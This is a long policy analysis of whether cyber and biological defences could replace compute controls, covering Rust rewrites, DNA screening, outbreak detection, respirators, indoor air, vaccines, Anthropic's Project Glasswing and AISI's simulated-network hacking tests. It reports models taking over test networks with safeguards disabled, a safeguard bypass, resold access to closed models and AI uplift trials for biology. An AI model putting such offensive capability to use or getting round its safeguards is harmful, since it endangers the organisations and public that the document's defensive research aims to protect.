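IFP wants to rewrite libraries that have few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation, but neglected libraries are less likely to have good tests. Parsers, which turn incoming data into a form that a program can use, are a sensible place to start because they are often the first code an attacker's input reaches. Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, has already replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, according to Vander Stoep. Patching individual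 flaws with frontier models is quicker than rewriting the code, but it leaves other memory errors in place.

Rewriting also depends on access to the best models, so overly broad controls can delay it. Gergely reports that American export controls made Fable temporarily unavailable in the summer of 2026. Bun's main translation was finished by then, but a project still in the middle of its translation would have had to stop or use a weaker model.

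### What a rewrite leaves untouched

Rust does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as letting a user open someone else's file. By Stenberg's count, Rust would not have prevented 67 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities. Botmonster Tech reports 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's Rust tools, none for memory errors. The Log4j flaw that exposed systems around the world in 2021 was in a library written in Java, which is also memory-safe.

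A faithful translation copies such mistakes. Klaus's team found the same error in the old and new versions of the Linux code. Both calculated the size of a video frame by multiplying three numbers supplied by the device, and the product could be too large for the space reserved for it, so the recorded size could be zero. Comparing the two versions would not have revealed the error, because both gave the same wrong result. The team noticed it only by looking at the value itself.

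Translation also adds faults. Most of the 19 faults in Bun's translation came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check always runs. The nearest Rust equivalent drops the check from the released program, so the instruction was lost and a feature for developers stopped working. In another case, the translation left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

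Rust often turns a dangerous memory error into a crash. This is usually safer, because an attacker who can only crash a program cannot steal its data. It helps less in a hospital system or a pumping station that has to keep running.

Attackers can also get in without exploiting a flaw in the software. A criminal who tricks an employee into giving up a password can log in as that employee, whatever language the program is written in. IFP expects attackers to turn to other methods as memory errors become rarer.

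Industrial equipment may benefit least from a rewrite in the time available. Its operators often leave old software in place for years, and IFP says its plan does not directly solve this. Certification also causes delays in some industries. Wallach lists Rust tools already approved for use in cars, but those for aircraft, railways and spacecraft are still on their suppliers' roadmaps. Disconnecting a controller from the internet will probably do more good than translating its code if nobody can update it within a few months.

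## Which advances in biodefence would reduce the need to control compute?

Screening orders for synthetic DNA comes closest to replacing controls on compute, because it can keep an attacker from getting the DNA even if the attacker has the model. Respirators and cleaner indoor air could stop some outbreaks from growing if enough people had them in advance. Early detection and fast vaccines would mostly reduce deaths. Toner's sketch of biological preparations includes all of these except cleaner air. At 2026 funding levels, none of these defences is likely to be in place worldwide before 2030, whereas open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

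### How biology differs from software

Someone who downloads a capable hacking model can use it the same day, but someone with an equally capable biology model still needs a laboratory, genetic material and enough skill to make experiments work. Governments can therefore intervene at several points other than chips.

Biodefences take longer to deploy than software defences. A browser company can send a fix to a billion users overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and then people have to accept it. The Covid vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Biodefence also has less room for failure, because a single release of a contagious virus can start a pandemic. Stopping 99 out of 100 attackers would be a great success for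 hospital computer networks, but it might not be enough to prevent a pandemic.

Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred, according to the policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). A government with its own laboratories could get around both DNA screening and chip controls. But *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors abilities that only state programmes once had. DNA screening is mainly a defence against these new actors.

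### How much does AI help a novice?

The largest public trial in a real laboratory found that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

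With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range: 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

AI helps much more with work on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when a novice used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

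Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial and found that bad advice from the models contributed to their failures. This counts against reading the trial as evidence that the real barrier is hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The reanalysis found that just 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate of the hands-on part to as much as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the bad advice.

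Repeating the trial with 2026 models would settle how much this matters. In IFP's guide, staff of Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the 2025 trial, predict that it will probably be the last of its kind to find no effect. That prediction seems reasonable. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Automation could make that experience less necessary. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation by Sequitur Research that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own.

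But novices may not be the main concern. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 of worrying biological research with its model Claude, and the users were scientists. Trained people already have the hands-on skills, so they can make more use of the computer-based help that AI is best at giving.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer supplies. Companies can screen these orders by using software to compare the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and by verifying that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. They can then refuse a suspicious order and report it.

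Sentinel Bio and its partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs it, and ordering it reveals more about a customer's purpose than buying a pipette does. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA. Live pathogens are a comparably important chokepoint, because someone who already has one doesn't need to build it.

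IFP's guide sets these targets for 2030:

- More than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers.
- 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.
- An attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers screen.
- Legitimate researchers can still buy DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

Attackers' uncertainty is meant to make up for incomplete coverage. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had the tracker.

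A simplified calculation indicates how much depends on what follows a refusal. If suppliers met both targets exactly and an attacker picked one at random, working checks would catch the order 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and miss it 28% of the time. Suppose that each refusal ends the attempt with probability p, because the police step in or the attacker gives up, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is then

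0.28 / (0.28 + 0.72p)

The figure is 100% if refusals have no consequences, 44% if half of them end the attempt and 28% if all of them do. IFP's model also includes attackers who never place an order because they fear investigation. Reporting and record-keeping therefore matter at least as much as refusal, and even a system that met every target would leave some risk.

Screening was voluntary for two decades. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Its methods were controversial, but several unpublished studies support the general finding. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include biologists, technologists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening.

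The United States took a large step towards screening DNA orders on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the previous policy let suppliers vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Desktop machines that make DNA in the laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised.

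The new US rules on synthetic DNA exempt privately funded buyers, and a later president could change them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the rules will make misuse harder but criticises their exemption for short fragments. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules do not cover desktop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Commerce Department to issue screening rules. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and to cover every supplier that sells in the United States, but neither bill had passed when NTI wrote in November.

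Even a strong American law would fall short of the global target. The United States has 25% of gene-length suppliers, the European Union 11% and China 33%. In IFP's model, screening brings little benefit until coverage is 50–60%, which the United States and the EU cannot reach alone. If every supplier in all three screened, coverage would be 69%, and about a third of suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen to reach 80%. The plan therefore needs cooperation from China, the country the chip controls are aimed at. Commercial pressure may help. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American purchasing rules to spread screening abroad. One German supplier has already adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

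The cost of screening DNA orders is a weak reason to delay it. In one study, AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, and a typical gene order costs $70–210. Staffing is a tighter constraint than money. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and none who work full-time on desktop synthesis machines. Screening software can also miss AI-designed sequences, and a study in *Science* found that design tools from about 2023 could produce sequences that got past it. Developers have since patched the software, and harmless proteins altered in the same way did not reliably keep their function. IFP therefore puts wider screening coverage first.

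### Finding an outbreak early

Metagenomic sequencing can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for, because it reads a sample of all the genetic material present, while an ordinary test checks for one known virus. This would matter most for an infection that spreads for weeks before people fall ill, since hospitals may notice other outbreaks sooner as patients arrive.

The largest American effort of this kind, CASPER, collected 1,206 wastewater samples from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). SecureBio, one of its partners, reports a total of 1.3 trillion sequencing reads. At under $1,000 per billion pairs of reads, repeating that sequencing would cost at most about $1.3 million, plus the cost of collecting and preparing samples.

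But CASPER averaged about 45 samples per site, or one every 16 days if each site had sampled evenly for two years. An outbreak that triples every five days would grow more than 30-fold between samples. A warning system has to sample far more often and analyse each sample within days.

A reasonable target is to detect a new virus before one in 1,000 people in the monitored area has caught it, which would cost around $10 million a year by one rough estimate. In a city of a million people, up to 1,000 could be infected by the time the virus was detected. If infections kept tripling every five days, about a quarter of the city would be infected 25 days later. The warning would come later if the outbreak began somewhere without monitoring.

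Sampling travellers could reduce that risk. Aircraft wastewater comes from people who can carry a virus between continents in a day. However, McLaren (2026) cautions in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the viral signal than on who contributes to a sample. SecureBio also sequences pooled nasal swabs.

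Governments have begun to fund pathogen monitoring on a small scale. England has monitored wastewater for polio for four years, and UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes a £3 million expansion to test each sample for many pathogens. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on a federal system.

### Stockpiles of respirators

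A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. It works against any airborne pathogen, even an unidentified one, and it can sit in a warehouse for years. The common disposable type, the N95, stops at least 95% of the particles in a standard test, though a poor fit lets unfiltered air in around the edges.

Early in 2020, American officials said that the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators needed in a severe pandemic. By January 2022 it held more than 750 million, and the government then gave away 400 million of them. The remaining 350 million would have given 50 million essential workers one respirator a day for a week.

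Reusable respirators would make a stockpile last much longer. Giving 50 million workers one disposable respirator a day for six months would take 9 billion respirators. At an assumed $30 each, reusable ones for the same workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus spare filters. A sensible target is to store one in advance, in the right town, for every worker who keeps food, water, power and hospitals going, and to train those workers to fit them. This needs no scientific advance, and a rich country could probably do it in a year or two if it decided to buy the respirators.

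### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaning the air protects people without asking them to do anything. If an infected person in a room gives off infectious particles at a steady rate E, their concentration settles at

concentration = E / (λ × V)

where V is the volume of the room and λ is the rate at which ventilation, filters and natural decay remove the particles. Raising λ from two room volumes an hour to four halves the concentration. Raising it to five, the minimum that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended in 2023, cuts it by 60%. A filter does much less for two people talking face to face.

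Far-ultraviolet lamps offer a much higher λ. They kill airborne microbes with light of about 222 nanometres, which hardly penetrates living skin or eyes. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, five lamps cut the concentration of airborne bacteria by over 98%, equivalent to changing the air 184 times an hour. The lamps also produce some ozone, which is harmful to breathe, and researchers have less evidence about the effects of decades of exposure than about those of short exposure.

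Results in ordinary buildings are more modest. A trial of germicidal ultraviolet units in South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear effect in its main analysis but about 12% fewer respiratory infections a week in a secondary one. The units were in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere.

Filtration and ventilation already have a practical target. In 2023 the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for how much clean air each type of room needs during an outbreak. Following it is mostly voluntary. Portable filters can go into schools and clinics within months, but building owners replace ventilation systems slowly. If they upgraded 5% of buildings a year, they would need 20 years to upgrade them all.

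### When would an outbreak shrink?

The reproduction number R is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. If R starts at 3, air cleaning halves transmission and masks cut the rest by 40%, then

R = 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

Each round of infection is then 10% smaller than the last. A thousand cases would lead to about 9,000 more before the outbreak died out, whereas at R = 3 they would lead to 3,000 in the next round alone. Vitalik (2025), *d/acc*, describes an imagined outbreak in 2042 that ends this way. Air filters are everywhere, and it is enough for 60% of people to put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and to stay at home if they test positive.

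The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the virus travels through the air, that the equipment is in place from the first day, and that people wear masks properly for months. It also assumes that both measures work everywhere, but few people wear masks at home and most homes have no air cleaning. If a third of infections happen at home and neither measure affects them, together they cut transmission by only 47%, and R comes to 1.6. The right-hand column below applies that correction to viruses of different contagiousness.

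| R with no measures | R if both measures work everywhere | R if they do nothing at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 or more others on average, so cleaner air and masks alone would not stop a disease that contagious.

### Vaccines within 100 days

The first fully tested Covid vaccine was authorised about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to cut this to 100 days. Vaccine design was already quick (Moderna gave its first trial dose after 66 days), so the savings have to come from trials and manufacturing. Under the plan, researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses in advance, then adapt the nearest one to the new threat. Regulators and manufacturers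 would agree their procedures beforehand.

CEPI, the international coalition that leads this work, sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026. The United States, by contrast, has cut funding for mRNA vaccines, the fastest type to adapt. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects worth almost $500 million.

A hundred days is also a long time in an outbreak. If each case infects three others (R = 3) and each round of infection takes five days, 100 days is 20 rounds. A single case would lead to about 3.5 billion (3<sup>20</sup>) in the twentieth round, though the virus would run short of people to infect before then. At R = 1.6 the figure would be about 12,000, and at 0.9 the outbreak would probably be over. Masks and filters that lower R can therefore help a great deal if a vaccine is coming, even if they are imperfect. The 100-day target is for authorisation and the start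 of large-scale production, so most people would wait longer for a dose.

### Which of these could replace denial?

A defence can replace controls on compute only if it keeps an attack from becoming a catastrophe even when the attacker has a capable AI model. The times below are rough judgements, counted from the end of 2026.

| Milestone | Could it replace denial? | Time needed at current funding |
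|---|---|---|
| DNA screening by 80% of suppliers | Partly, against small groups | 4–8 years |
| Detection at one infection in 1,000 | No, it reduces losses | 3–5 years in a few rich countries, over 10 worldwide |
| Reusable respirators for essential workers | Partly, by keeping vital services running | No date; 1–2 years if governments paid |
| Clean air in most shared buildings | Yes for moderately contagious airborne viruses, if combined with masks | 15–20 years or more |
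| Vaccine within 100 days | No, it reduces losses | 5–10 years for familiar virus families |

The estimate for screening assumes that Congress passes a law in 2027 or 2028 and that China follows. Without China, screening could take much longer to put in place. Live pathogens and short DNA fragments would still need separate controls.

A delay of four to seven months in the spread of a model is too short for any of these programmes, and chip controls would do little to lengthen that delay for a small group. With even one extra year, a government could stockpile respirators, but it could not refit its schools and offices, so work on indoor air has to start long before anyone demonstrates a dangerous model.

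## What did the 2026 head start in cyber defence achieve?

In April 2026 about 50 organisations began using a powerful unreleased model to find flaws in their own software. By September anyone could download a model with similar hacking capabilities. Large software companies used the months in between to fix flaws at a record rate. Open-source projects, many of which depend on unpaid volunteers, fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic found in them. AI-assisted attacks then rose, mostly through weaknesses that organisations could have removed without any new model. This episode is the closest thing so far to a test of the argument for temporary controls, although the head start came from AI companies withholding models, and chip controls played little direct part.

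### Who got early access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public because it expected attackers to misuse it. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it shared the model with organisations whose software many others depend on. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Confidentiality agreements at first stopped partners from publishing their findings. Anthropic relaxed that rule in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

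On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 partners in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The total of about 200 partners was at most about 0.1% of that number.

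Ten days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the example the company reviewed had turned up only minor, already known flaws. The order did not cover older models, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. Any partners that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access to it until the restrictions ended later that month.

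### Thousands of flaws found, a few hundred fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. These companies employ people who know the code and can change it the same day.

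Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and judged 91% to be real and 62% to be serious. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had already addressed the first point. Maintainers were still within the 90 days they customarily get to fix a flaw before its details become public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. Many are also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

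The 90-day explanation no longer applies to the flaws reported in spring. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has tracked Anthropic's public ledger of its open-source findings. The September and November figures below come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
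|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 75 (serious only) | 202 | 217 |

Garrity calls this "a staggering failure", since 217 is only 0.6% of 37,966. That comparison is too harsh, because nobody outside Anthropic has yet heard about most of the suspected flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 4,866 flaws that were still open, excluding duplicates and withdrawals, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

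Checking the findings takes a lot of human work. On 8 October Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 suspected flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic says 94% of its findings are real, but the maintainers of curl have assessed 25 of its reports and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Volunteers have to read every false alarm, though curl may attract more of them than most projects because it is unusually well tested.

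The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October because some of those volunteers needed a rest (Gascón 2026, *Newsletter #017*). It kept watch for emergencies during the pause, and none came. It still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far. The pause began in the same month that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview.

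Patching went much faster elsewhere. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A single November bulletin, CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, lists 318 fixes from the software company Atlassian and 204 for Chrome. Many of the year's fixes would have happened without early access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing, because models on general sale find flaws too. Anthropic's customers used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

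### The tests on simulated networks

While defenders were patching, Britain's AISI measured how well new models could attack. It builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and tells a model to take them over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, and it completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

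| Reported | Model | Range | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
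| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The spring and May results, reported in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, suggest that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its main rival, was short. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but judging by these results, OpenAI had matched the original Mythos Preview within weeks.

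Zero Energy is a much harder target. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and it follows many recommended defensive practices. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the model to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model use, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

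The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly cautions that the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. A company with a security team would also have had about 15 hours to notice a run of median length. But one developer's successive models went from no successes to succeeding in every completed run, which is good evidence that the underlying ability rose quickly during 2026.

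### How long a fix takes to arrive

A fix protects only those who install it. Publishing one can temporarily increase the risk to everyone else, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

Maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found, according to Anthropic. Installing the fix takes much longer. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which predates these models, found that organisations had left 85% of such flaws open 30 days after a fix came out, 50% after 55 days and 8% after a year. Since researchers customarily publish a flaw's details about 45 days after the fix, more than half of those flaws would still have been open when the details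 appeared.

Some organisations can't patch quickly even when warned. The 2017 WannaCry attack began 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited, but it still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

These delays leave little of a five-month head start. If a maintainer takes two weeks to write a fix and a typical organisation takes three months to install it, a flaw had to reach the maintainer by late May to be closed by early September. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious open-source flaws, out of thousands it suspected. Browsers and cloud services update automatically, so they can be fixed much faster, though a hospital's scanners may take longer.

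Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing less is probably the more useful advice for organisations that take three months to install a fix, because a system that can't be reached from the internet is harder to attack even if it is out of date.

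Patching in a hurry can also cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The other three have no reported link to patching. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and neither the government nor the companies had evidence that the outages were connected or caused by cyberattacks.

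### Attacks since September

For most of 2026, defenders found flaws at a record rate with no sign of a matching increase in attacks. This was still true in late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In early November, British officials still had not seen exploitation of software flaws rise in line with discoveries.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

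The two November statements can both be true, because much of what the NCSC describes does not require a newly discovered flaw. Its examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which a human attacker might have missed for years but an AI agent can find in minutes. The agency said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools are also fairly easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier.

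Figures from Japan show a larger jump. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was almost eight times as high. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the number of reports may overstate the number of break-ins, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

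The rise fits the timing of GLM-5.3's arrival in September, but that is weak evidence that the model caused it. Attackers also had better software for directing AI agents and could buy stolen or resold access to closed models. Investigators have been looking harder for signs of AI since the summer, so they would have found more even if attackers had changed nothing. Nobody has published a count of attacks that uses the same definition before and after September.

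### Would a longer delay have helped?

Anthropic created the head start by choosing whom to serve, which it could also have done without chip controls. The controls may have helped indirectly by slowing Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but there is no good way to measure how much. They did not restrict resold access, because those customers use an American company's model on its own chips. The developer's safeguards matter more in those cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests of attempts to bypass its hacking safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

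It is also hard to know how many attacks the head start prevented. Garrity points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally mean that people fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Most published flaws are never known to be exploited, so a low figure was likely either way. A better test would compare how many flaws attackers exploited in software that Glasswing partners scanned in spring and in similar software that nobody scanned until autumn. Anthropic and its partners have most of the data needed for this test.

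The NCSC's finding that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks is encouraging, because organisations can protect themselves without waiting for a better model. It also weakens the case that they mainly needed more time. They had known for years that they should remove forgotten keys and install updates, and might still not have done so with a further six months of delay. Good practice may not be enough for much longer, since Zero Energy followed much of it and was still breached. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, attackers could download something comparable between March and June 2027.

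A longer head start would probably have been worthwhile for large software companies, because they were fixing newly discovered flaws every week, but it would have helped the open-source projects in Anthropic's ledger only a little. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 suspected flaws to its total and marked 15 more as fixed. Even if the real number of fixes was several times higher, the projects would have fixed very few of the remaining flaws in two more months at that pace. They would have benefited more from extra people to check reports and write fixes.

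## Can defenders with more compute stay ahead once others have the same models?

Governments could let defenders have better models and run many more copies of them, instead of keeping a capability from attackers. This is most likely to work for software whose users install fixes within days. It would help much less at a hospital that takes three months to install a fix, and even less against a new biological virus. A large compute advantage also helps defenders most if they get the model first, so it does not entirely replace the delay that temporary controls are meant to provide.

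### Better models and more copies

Toner has heard people argue that GPT-6 could defend against hackers who use GPT-5, or that Claude 5 could help develop vaccines against viruses designed with Claude 4. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but sees it as one way to use an adaptation buffer. In these examples, the defender leads in quality because its model can do things the attacker's cannot. That lead currently lasts a few months against attackers who use open-weight models.

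A defender with more compute can also run more copies of the same model than a rival, or run them faster. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this could still protect people when models are close to the best possible performance at a skill. If a model already finds every flaw in a program, a better model adds nothing, but an owner running 10,000 copies can check 10,000 programs in the time a rival with one copy takes to check one.

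More compute does not always make up for a less capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardest simulated network, but its successors did. A small lead in capability can also be decisive when two sides compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit.

### Why defence can gain when both sides spend more

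In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In the two cases they studied, ground invasions and searches for unknown software flaws, extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

For example, a wall along half a border is of little use, because an invader can go round it. Doubling the budget would close the whole border and make the wall far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

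For software, suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, each at random. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of flaws known only to the attacker is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if each finds all 100, it has none. The number rises at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, then falls as the defender finds nearly all of them.

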